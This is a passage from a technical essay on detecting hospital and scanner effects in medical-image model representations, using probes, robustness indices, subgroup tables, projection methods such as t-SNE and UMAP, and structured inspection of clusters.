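Centre effects can also be checked without class labels. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They averaged the tile representations of each slide and reduced the averages to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. Then they computed the silhouette score with the two hospitals as the clusters. A high score is bad here because it means the slides form separate groups by hospital.

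Scores for eight models ranged from 0.03 for KEEP to 0.69 for PLIP. They were strongly correlated with the original Robustness Index, which the team computed with k = 25 (absolute correlation 0.89). Two random slides share one of the six tumour types about 20% of the time and one of the two hospitals about 51% of the time, so on these data an index below about 0.40 would mean that the hospital dominates. All eight models had an index above that level, though below 1.

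The silhouette score does not measure whether the representation separates the tumour types. CHIEF and Virchow2 had similar scores, 0.28 and 0.30. But when Meseguer and colleagues assigned each slide to the tumour type with the most similar average representation, accuracy (averaged over the types) was 63% with CHIEF and 78% with Virchow2. The score also depends on the t-SNE picture, which does not preserve distances faithfully. I would therefore use it as a quick first check for collections without class labels.

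### Predicting the nuisance variable

Another procedure is to train a simple classifier, often called a *probe*, to predict the nuisance variable:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Split the data into training and test sets, keeping all images from one slide or patient on the same side. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the patient.
3. Train the probe to predict the centre from the representation.
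4. Compare its test accuracy with guessing, and with the accuracy of a similar probe for the wanted class.

De Jong and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. It predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy from Phikon-v2, and with 95.7% accuracy even from Virchow2. It predicted the cancer type with 83% and 79% accuracy, respectively.

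The Camelyon results of Grisi and colleagues show how little such accuracies can reveal about the structure of a representation. Their probe took a majority vote among the nearest neighbours:

| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, centre | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virchow2** | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 |
| **UNI2-h** | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| **UNI** | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| **Phikon-v2** | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

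All these representations contain information about both the diagnosis and the centre. The index differs because it measures which of the two has more influence on distance when they conflict. Centre accuracy ranked the 20 models in almost the same order as the index, but it ranged only from 95.7% to 99.9%, and those differences would be easy to dismiss without the index.

### Why a predictable variable may go unused

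In the two-number representation z = (a·o, b·t), the second number shows exactly whether an X-ray has the text mark. A downstream model that gives this number zero weight produces the same diagnosis with or without the mark. The probe therefore shows that the representation contains this information, but not whether a downstream model uses it.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) makes the distinction formal. A variable M is *decodable* if some classifier of a chosen type can predict it from the representation with a small enough error. A downstream model f *uses* M if changing M alone changes the distribution of its outputs:

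P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for some m₁ and m₂

O is the input, and "do" means setting M to a value instead of observing it. The paper proves that information can be decodable from a representation without being used.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) confirms this for real networks, using image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. So a model may also rely on a variable that a probe fails to recover.

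*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* tests whether models trained to measure breast density also contain information about race. Classifiers built on three density models predicted self-reported race with 73% to 76% accuracy, whether or not the density model had seen racial variation in training. A model that never saw such variation could not have learned race as a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned the density models for this test, which may have added some of the information. Freezing the encoder would have avoided this.

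This defence does not work for clustering or a search for similar scans, which use the distances as they are and have no weights to set to zero. A neighbour count already measures how much they use the nuisance variable. Even with trained weights, de Jong and colleagues doubt that a downstream model can discard the centre completely, because the directions that represent centre and biology probably overlap. They found that logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the tiles that nearest neighbours had misclassified because of the centre.

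Whether a downstream model relies on the centre also depends on its training data. To test this, Grisi and colleagues repeated an experiment from PathoROB. They trained classifiers to predict the biological class while gradually increasing the correlation between class and centre in the training set, from none to complete. They kept the number of tiles from each class and each centre the same, and used the same balanced test set throughout. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three datasets. The rank correlations were weaker on centres absent from training, between 0.64 and 0.85.

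This is the best evidence that the neighbour tests measure something that matters in practice. It is also a reason not to be alarmed by high probe accuracy, since a classifier trained on a balanced set gains little from using the centre. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a controlled study of soft-tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness for several foundation models, especially after a few slides with varied stains were added to the training data. One of these models was Virchow, which had scored below 1 on the original index.

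### Breaking accuracy down by subgroup

With a finished downstream model, the people doing the check can look for the effect directly. They split the test set by the nuisance variable and by the true class, then compute the accuracy in every cell. Splitting by the nuisance variable alone can miss the problem entirely. The invented collection of 200 X-rays shows why, if the text model's two clusters serve as its diagnoses:

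| Correct diagnoses | With text mark | Without text mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 |
| **Healthy** | 0 of 5 | 95 of 95 |

The model is wrong about every patient who breaks the usual pattern, but a comparison of hospitals would find no difference, because accuracy is 95% both for X-rays with the mark and for those without it. There are often few such patients, and if the model is wrong about all of a group of five, its true accuracy on such cases could still be about 50%. Collecting more of them is usually worth the effort.

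A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the model uses the nuisance variable, because one hospital may also have sicker or older patients, or blurrier images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses, among other methods, test-set resampling, which can make subgroups more alike in other respects before they're compared. Scanning the same slides on two machines is better still, because the tissue is then identical.

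### Fine-tuning in 2026

Developers now use the PathoROB index to show that they have reduced centre effects. In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, reported that further training had raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported similar results for seven models:

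| PathoROB index | Before | July method | November method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virchow2** | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **Midnight-12k** | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **UNI2-h** | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **Phikon-v2** | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The November method uses a dataset of tissue sections prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Given a tile, the model has to find the matching piece of tissue among hundreds of tiles that all share one combination of stain and scanner, different from that of the given tile. Recognising the stain or scanner therefore doesn't help, and the model has to rely on the tissue. The developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so their scores on it are probably slightly too high. They also note that the July paper did not describe its training method.

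Filiot and colleagues used k-means to cluster Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon tiles from five Dutch centres. Before fine-tuning, the clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 with the centres and 0.00 with the presence of cancer. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.01 and 0.67, although none of the five centres had contributed to it. The method worked less well for the older Phikon, which went from 0.01 to only 0.24 on PathoROB's Camelyon data.

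### Random numbers pass many of these tests

A representation made of random numbers contains no information about the centre, so a probe cannot predict it, the centres don't form separate groups, and a downstream model does equally badly at every centre. On the January 2025 data, random numbers would have a Robustness Index of about 1, higher than nine of the ten foundation models. On Camelyon, they would score about 0.5 on the PathoROB index, far above Phikon-v2's 0.02.

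Single-cell biologists have met this problem. One of their standard scores for batch-effect removal, principal component regression comparison, measures the relative drop in the share of variation that batch explains after integration. If batch explained 20% before and 1% after, the score is (20 − 1)/20 = 0.95. Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) left this score out of their evaluation in *VampPrior Unleashed* because an embedding of pure noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution, scores close to the optimum.

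Stirn and colleagues add that structureless embeddings also maximise Rautenstrauch and Ohler's repaired batch silhouette. In Stirn and colleagues' kidney data, the usual version of a popular integration model scored 0.85 on this silhouette, and their own version scored 0.76. But the usual version's clusters matched the cell types less well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.50 compared with 0.67 for theirs. Stirn and colleagues have an interest in explaining away their lower batch score, though the cell-type figures support them.

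Partial erasure is harder to notice than pure noise. McCarter (2026) explains in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* that if one batch is rich in a cell type that another lacks, the two batches should look different. A method that forces them to match removes this real difference along with the technical one. The same would happen with data from a cancer hospital and a screening clinic.

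The remedy is to report a score for the wanted class beside every score for the nuisance variable. In de Jong and colleagues' study, a small model designed for robustness had the lowest centre accuracy, 69%, but also the lowest cancer-type accuracy, 49%. The 2026 fine-tuning results were better on this check. The November method changed the accuracy of predicting the class from neighbours by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the three datasets. Running every test on a shuffled copy of the representations also helps, because it shows what score to expect when no information is left.

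### Variables that nobody recorded

All of these tests need metadata that records the nuisance variable. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot identify a nuisance variable that nobody specified in advance, and neither can the neighbour counts, the probes or the subgroup tables.

A recorded variable can also stand in for a more specific one. In Filiot and colleagues' picture of the original Phikon-v2 representations, three of the five Dutch centres, all using the same scanner model, formed a single cluster. The variable recorded was the centre, but much of the effect probably came from the scanner. Someone who compared only those three centres might have concluded that the model was robust to differences between centres.

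A column also doesn't help if its value never changes. In the stripped versions of the Alzheimer's scans, a column for skull-stripping would have had the same value for patients and controls.

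## Looking at a projection without being misled by it

The tests against metadata can only find nuisance variables that somebody recorded. Plotting the representations sometimes reveals a group that nobody expected. A *projection* reduces the several hundred numbers for each input to two, so that every input can be plotted as a point on a page. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, list discoveries made this way, including clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts, wrong labels and duplicated samples.

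A projection uses two numbers to represent each point instead of several hundred, so every method loses some information. The conclusions a reader can safely draw from the plot depend on which information the method is designed to preserve.

### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation. A PCA plot shows each input's position along these two directions. Because the plot leaves out all other directions, distant points can land on top of each other, but no two points land further apart than they are in the full representation.

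PCA also gives the share of the total variation that the picture retains. In de Bodt and colleagues' examples, the share was 49% for 23,800 mouse brain cells but less than 7% for 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, which appeared as a blur.

*t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together and largely ignores longer distances. It works in five steps:

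1. For each input i, turn its distances d to the other inputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Close inputs get most of the probability:

   p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

2. Choose σᵢ so that the input has a set number of effective neighbours, called the *perplexity*. Formally, the entropy of its probabilities, in bits, should equal log₂ of the perplexity.
3. Combine the two directions, so that the values for all pairs of the n inputs add up to 1:

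   pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

4. Place the points on the page and compute similar values from their distances e there:

   qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k, l

5. Move the points little by little to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), and stop when no small move helps.

The mismatch is large when two neighbours (high p) are plotted far apart (low q), and much smaller when two points that aren't neighbours are plotted close together. Different starting positions can also lead to different final plots.

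Suppose two X-rays are at a squared distance of 1 from a given X-ray, and a third is at a squared distance of 9. If 2σ² is 2, the probabilities in step 1 are about 49.5% for each of the first two and 0.9% for the third.

*UMAP* (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each input to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and arranges this network on the page. All points repel each other, but linked points also attract. De Bodt and colleagues explain that this attraction is stronger than in t-SNE, which makes clusters more compact. Some of the white space in a UMAP plot therefore comes from the method rather than the data.

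### One picture, two very different datasets

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, start from the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance in step 1 changes neither the probabilities nor the picture. The numerator and every term in the denominator shrink by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

Real representations can have such distances. For example, each input can have one extra number that equals √(C/2) for that input and 0 for all others. Any two inputs then differ in two of the extra numbers, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. The extra numbers contain nothing that the inputs have in common.

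With C = 100, the distances of 1, 1 and 3 in the X-ray example become 10.05, 10.05 and 10.44. If the two close X-rays are in the same cluster as the original and the third is in another, the original's silhouette falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but the change doesn't affect the t-SNE plot.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs at every perplexity. With two clusters of equal size, a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

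They also built such an "impostor" for a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell. The impostor's cells are all nearly the same distance from each other, yet its t-SNE picture is almost indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP also gave similar pictures for both, although the clusters changed places.

The impostor keeps all distances in the same order, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours. The best k-means grouping into a given number of clusters is also the same, because the constant adds an equal amount to the k-means objective for every such grouping. The groups in a t-SNE picture may therefore still be real, but the theorem means that the picture can't show whether they are far apart or barely distinguishable.

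When all distances between points are nearly equal, even the groups in a projection become unreliable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced very different pictures. They chose these changes deliberately, but nearly equal distances are common in data with many dimensions.

t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful. Independent noise in hundreds of coordinates adds roughly such a constant, so t-SNE filters most of it out. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit.

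### An added point and a hidden outlier

A t-SNE picture can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added a single point at the average of the others. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE picture but were still visible in the PCA picture.

With so many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the average is only about half its squared distance to another point. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up much of their probability in step 1. The same happened with 5,000 points. A single added point distorted UMAP pictures less, though several could change the shapes of the clusters.

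This probably rarely happens by accident, since Bergam and colleagues chose the worst position. But because it can happen, a shapeless t-SNE picture is not enough to conclude that the representation has no clusters.

Outliers are a more common problem. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and all the other points by roughly the width of those points. They prove that in a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE picture, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2.

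The cause is again in step 1, which gives every input a full set of neighbours, even if the nearest is very far away, so its point must lie fairly close to another point on the page. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds separate from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them in. A corrupted scan could disappear into an ordinary cluster in the same way.

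### The elephant dispute

Biologists had argued about these pictures before the theorems appeared. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the picture with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene measurements. On average, more than 70% of the cells in the two lists combined appeared in only one of them, so the lists shared fewer than 14 cells on average.

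A network trained to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the two measures test something t-SNE and UMAP don't attempt. They found that a cell's neighbours in the picture were of the same type more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for the elephant and for PCA. Yet t-SNE and UMAP kept only 15% to 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, so a cell usually lands among cells of its own type, but often not beside the ones it was closest to in the original data. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells of known type and reached the same conclusion.

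This is a convincing answer to the elephant example. However, Lause and colleagues expressly leave aside the rest of the 2023 paper, which contains a result that matters more for nuisance variables. Chari and Pachter used two integration methods to merge pancreas cells measured with two technologies. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP pictures one seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all. Anyone judging by the pictures would have wrongly concluded that one method worked better.

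Both sides agree that projections distort distances and shouldn't be the input to later calculations, but they disagree about whether projections are good for forming hypotheses. Lause and colleagues seem right that they are, since a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check.

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE shows compact, well-separated clusters in the data as clusters in the picture. But someone checking a representation starts with the picture and needs to know whether its clusters exist in the data, which these proofs don't establish. Real data may also not meet the proofs' conditions. In 2021, Yang and colleagues found clustered real-world datasets that t-SNE did not show as clustered.

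### What to read from the picture

For t-SNE and UMAP, the evidence supports roughly these readings:

| In the picture | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| **Two inputs lie close together** | They probably come from the same region, but may not be nearest neighbours |
| **A small group has something odd in common** | A lead worth following |
| **A wide gap separates two groups** | The groups may be far apart or barely distinguishable |
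| **One group is larger or looser than another** | Little about how varied its members are |
| **Group A is closer to B than to C** | Nothing reliable |
| **No point stands alone** | Outliers may still exist |

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of published practice, found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters in projections that don't preserve them. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that projections can also lose differences in density and show trajectories that don't exist. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from genetics, where a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

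A projection can suggest something worth investigating, even though the gaps between its groups are unreliable. *Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) describes a study in which four people explored interactive UMAP projections, three of them using photographs from ImageNet. One participant, who worked in science communication, noticed a small isolated group of fish held by people. Image models are known to recognise "trophy fish" such as tench partly by the fingers holding them. When the participant recomputed the projection for a subset of the images, this group moved much closer to the other fish. The study was small and the finding was already known, but someone without deep expertise made it by looking at the projection.

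### Colouring the same picture

The following procedure makes use of such leads without trusting the picture too far:

1. Draw the representations with PCA and with t-SNE or UMAP.
2. Keep the points where they are and colour them by label, then by each nuisance variable, then by simple statistics of the input.
3. Repeat the drawing with other random seeds, other settings and resampled data.
4. Measure any group that survives in the original representation, and open the inputs behind it.

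For images, simple statistics include average brightness, contrast, image size and the share of black pixels. They need no metadata, so they can reveal a nuisance variable that nobody recorded. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend drawing the points in random order, because a large group can otherwise cover a small one.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) shows PCA and t-SNE plots of tissue tiles, coloured by tissue class and by the hospital that supplied them. The tiles separated clearly by hospital with UNI2-h, Hibou-L and Phikon-v2. With the paper's own model, the hospitals were intermingled and tumour separated from normal tissue. The paper also reports that distances between hospitals tended to be larger than distances between tissue classes, a comparison that is reasonable for PCA but not for t-SNE.

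Colours can also suggest a more specific cause. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) describes projections in which brain scans separated by site, with one site far from the rest. That site was the only one that used a GE scanner with a spiral scanning pattern, while most of the others used Siemens scanners with a linear pattern. The scanner is a plausible explanation, but the projections can't separate its effect from that of the scanning pattern.

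A projection that mixes the groups is weaker evidence than one that separates them. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned the same tissue specimens on six machines and drew UMAP pictures for five models. The slides grouped by scanner for every model except UNI. The team then trained downstream models to predict a lung cancer mutation and measured how much the prediction for each specimen varied between scanners, relative to that specimen's average prediction. This variation was 0.40 with UNI and 0.32 with H-Optimus-0, so someone choosing between the two by their UMAP pictures would have picked UNI, whose predictions were less stable. The two results don't contradict each other, because a downstream model may ignore or amplify what is in a representation.

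PCA components after the first two are worth plotting too. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* uses 127,118 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to compare a foundation model with a model trained on CheXpert itself. X-rays of men and women differed clearly along each of the first four PCA components in the foundation model, but showed no obvious separation in the other model. The differences were generally harder to see with t-SNE, whose axes have no fixed meaning.

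The foundation model also showed larger differences between racial groups. But Glocker and colleagues report that Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients, so age could explain some of these differences. Colouring the projection by race and by age, or comparing patients of similar age, would help to separate the two effects.

### Repeating the projection

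The same projection method can produce different pictures of the same data. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, always with default settings. On some datasets the pictures barely changed, while on others even the number of visible clusters differed between runs.

They shifted, rotated and rescaled the pictures to line them up, then gave each point its median position. The median picture did about as well as a single run on standard quality measures, and using it prevents anyone from choosing a favourable run, whether on purpose or not. They also suggest ways to show the variation, such as an ellipse around each point to mark how far it moves, but have not yet tested which of these helps people most.

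A pattern that recurs across runs can still be an artifact. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on a single smooth cloud of random points. The projections showed patches of high and low density that were not in the cloud. These patches looked almost the same across 1,000 runs because every run fitted the same accidental arrangement of points. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run reduced this effect with little loss of quality, but larger disturbances hid finer detail. Another option is to draw a different sample of inputs for each run.

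Even trying different random seeds would not reveal the impostor blood cells. They have the same probabilities as the original cells, so each seed produces the same picture for both.

### Checking the neighbours before the drawing

When an expected cluster is missing or split, either the representation or the drawing may be responsible. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two by examining the network of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. Each link in the network has a weight, and each input gets two scores:

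precision = weight of links to inputs with the same label / weight of all links

recall = T / (T + αF + (1 − α)G)

Among the inputs with the same label as this one, T is the number linked directly to it, F is the number not linked directly to it, and G is the number it cannot reach even through a chain of links between inputs with that label. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how tightly linked a group has to be.

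Suppose an X-ray is linked to two of the four other X-rays with its label and has no path to the remaining two, which are linked to each other. Then T, F and G are all 2, and recall is 2/4. Adding a link to either of the remaining two raises T to 3 and lowers F to 1 and G to 0. Recall is then 3/4 if α = 1, or 1 if α = 0.

Precision and recall help with choosing a perplexity. Van der Hoorn and colleagues tried t-SNE on three clearly separate clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and the plot split each cluster into fragments. At 68, both were 1. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the link weight was between clusters.

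Precision and recall can also show that a split is an artefact. In a UMAP picture of 19,029 brain fibres, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. Recall for the split class was very high with α at 0, so the network connected all of it. A second run with the same settings drew the class in one piece, which confirmed that the split came from the drawing. Precision was lower for some of the class's points because they had links to the class in between, so the two classes really were close.

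The labels can be any set of categories, so the same calculation works with hospitals. High precision for hospitals means the network already separates the X-rays by hospital before the projection is drawn. The score should be compared with a baseline, because if one hospital supplied 80% of the X-rays, its precision would be about 0.8 by chance.

Precision and recall can't detect exaggerated separation either. The impostor blood cells have the same t-SNE network as the original cells, so they get the same scores. To find out how far apart two groups are, you have to measure the distances in the full representations. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any such calculation on the two-dimensional picture, which would rule out the silhouettes that Meseguer and colleagues computed.

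A histogram is a good addition to the silhouette score. Half of the inputs are used to find the centres of the two groups in the original representation, and the histogram shows where the other half fall along the line between those centres. Two peaks with a dip between them suggest a real gap, while a single broad hump suggests that t-SNE or UMAP has cut a continuous cloud in two. The halves are kept separate because, with hundreds of dimensions, a line chosen to separate some points will often separate those same points by luck.

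### A perfect picture can still leave the feature unknown

The invented representation z = (a·o, b·t) consists of two numbers, so a plot of the 200 X-rays has no distortion. The opacity model's points form two groups by opacity, and the text model's points form two groups by text mark. But when the points are coloured by diagnosis, the two plots are mirror images of each other.

Colouring by text mark doesn't help much in telling the two models apart. In the text model, all 100 X-rays in one group have the mark and none in the other do. In the opacity model, 90 X-rays in one group and 10 in the other have it, because most X-rays with an opacity also have the mark. On a crowded plot, both models would appear to separate the X-rays by mark. It's best to give the 20 X-rays that have only the mark or only an opacity their own plot or a stronger colour.

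In this example, the positions are exact and both features are recorded. When images from a real collection are coloured by brightness, the colours may match the groups because the model encodes brightness, or because it encodes something else that the brighter images have in common. The colours show which variables vary with the groups, but not which part of the input the model used to form them.

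## Reading the examples behind a cluster or feature

Colouring a projection only tests variables that somebody has recorded or computed. Looking at the inputs can reveal a cause that nobody thought of. Lowe and colleagues looked at theirs and noticed that their clusters of house numbers followed the colour and font of the digits. But people easily see patterns, even in groups that have none, so it matters which inputs they look at and what they know beforehand.

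### Which members to open

In the invented X-ray collection, the text model's mostly-pneumonia cluster contains 100 X-rays, all with the text mark. Ninety of them also show an opacity. The other ten have only the mark, and five of those are labeled "healthy".

Most people would first open the X-rays closest to the cluster's centre. These all show both an opacity and a mark, so the cluster looks like a set of textbook pneumonias. The ten X-rays with only the mark are farthest from the centre and closest to the other cluster. Anyone who opens them can see that opacity is not the feature the cluster's members share.

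| What to open | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Random members** | Estimating how common a property is | Rare artefacts need many draws |
| **Members near the centre** | A quick idea of the typical member | Properties that usually occur together can't be told apart |
| **Members near the boundary** | Cases where those properties come apart | Many are blurred, damaged or ambiguous |
| **Nearest neighbours of one input** | Seeing what the representation treats as alike | Says little about the rest of the cluster |
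| **Members whose label disagrees** | Finding shortcuts and wrong labels | Empty if the artefact and the label always coincide |
| **Random non-members** | Checking that a property is special to the cluster | None of its own, but people often skip it |

In this example, the members with the unexpected label are the most worth inspecting. All five healthy X-rays in the text model's cluster have a mark and no opacity, whereas the five in the opacity model's cluster have an opacity and no mark. With real data, someone with medical training would also have to judge whether each "healthy" label is correct.

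Researchers inspect directions in a representation as well as clusters. An input's *activation* along a direction v is the weighted sum Σ vⱼzⱼ of the numbers zⱼ in its representation. Interpretability researchers often call such a direction a feature. We call it a *learned feature* to distinguish it from a property of the input. Researchers usually name a learned feature by examining the inputs with the highest activations.

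*Circuit Insights* (2025) warns that if a learned feature responds to several things, the highest activations usually show only the dominant one. *DECODE* (2026), which studies learned features in a language model, therefore divides the activating examples into four bands by activation strength and draws five from each. It adds random examples that don't activate the feature, because activating examples alone can't show whether a description is specific.

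The evidence for spreading the sample is mixed. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that drawing from the top tenth of activations gave marginally better descriptions than sampling across the range, but a language model both wrote and scored those descriptions. A person looking for an unexpected artefact has more reason to sample widely, since the artefact may not appear in the strongest examples.

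### How many to open

If an artefact occurs in a share p of a cluster, the probability of seeing it at least once in n random draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the cluster with the artefact | Chance of seeing it in 20 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 99% | 14 |
| **10%** | 88% | 29 |
| **5%** | 64% | 59 |
| **1%** | 18% | 299 |

About twenty images fit on a screen, and a random sample of that size misses an artefact present in 5% of the images more than a third of the time. By the same formula, if n draws contain no artefact, we can be 95% confident that its share is below roughly 3/n, so twenty clean images only rule out shares above about 15%.

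These figures are optimistic, because a single odd image rarely makes anyone suspicious. The chance of seeing a 5% artefact at least twice in 20 draws is 26%, and it takes 93 draws to raise that to 95%. People also miss some artefacts. If they notice the artefact in only half of the images that contain it, the effective p is 2.5%, and the chance of noticing it at least once in 20 draws falls to 40%.

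The draws must be random and come from the whole cluster, because if the artefact sits at the edge, no number of central members would be enough to find it. Opening 59 images from each of 20 clusters, or 1,180 in total, takes under two hours at five seconds each.

### Naming a cluster before seeing its labels

Someone who knows that a cluster is 95% pneumonia will look for pneumonia in it. The following procedure prevents this, and also tests whether the name works on inputs that played no part in choosing it:

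1. Divide the collection into two halves, keeping each patient's images together.
2. From one half, show random members of the cluster next to random non-members, with labels, file names and metadata hidden.
3. Have two readers, working apart, each write down a name for the cluster.
4. From the other half, mix members and non-members, and ask a new person to sort them using only the written name.
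5. Compare the names and the sorting results, and only then look at the labels.

The radiology study also used half of its patients to name learned features and the other half to score the names. Each feature had 50 examples, 25 that activated it and 25 that did not.

A wrong name can still score well at step 4. For the text model's cluster, the name "lung opacity" fits 90% of the members and 10% of the non-members, so sorting by it would be about 90% accurate. The name "text mark" would be 100% accurate, but with only a few dozen images the difference might go unnoticed. Adding inputs that have only one of the two properties fixes this.

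### Intruder tests

An intruder test measures a group's coherence without asking anyone to name the group. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) developed one in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which represent each topic in a text collection by assigning a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Researchers had mostly assumed that people would find these topics meaningful.

The team showed people six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it would not stand out just for being rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic has no common theme, people have to guess, and about one in six picks the intruder. The score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder.

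A second test checked how the model assigned topics to documents. People saw a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics. The model had given one of these topics a low probability for that document, and people had to pick out the topic that didn't belong.

Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, using 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. The correlated topic model usually predicted the words of unseen documents best, but its topics scored worst on the human tests. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with lower scores on these tests.

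One low-scoring topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

The choice of intruder affects the score. Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated topic model may have scored badly partly because some intruders came from closely related topics and were hard to spot. An intruder that is too easy to spot inflates the score, since almost any cluster of X-rays would pass if the intruder were a photograph of a dog.

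For images, the same test uses five random members and one non-member. Eight people guessing at random have only about a 3% chance of getting four or more right, so four correct answers are decent evidence that the cluster is coherent, but they don't show what it is based on. If the test uses five ordinary members of the text model's cluster and a healthy X-ray without the mark, people could find the intruder by looking at either the lungs or the text. An intruder with an opacity but no mark would show which they used, because they could find it only by the missing text.

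### Neuron 221

A group can pass all these tests and still have a misleading name. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron and looked at the sentences that gave it the highest values.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had a different theme in each dataset. Those from the question website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had read only the Quora sentences would probably have called it a song neuron.

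To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and others were ten random sentences. Two annotators looked at each set:

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| **Top ten for a neuron (25 sets)** | 80% | 8% |
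| **Top ten for a random direction (33 sets)** | 82% | 18% |
| **Random sentences (29 sets)** | 14% | 38% |

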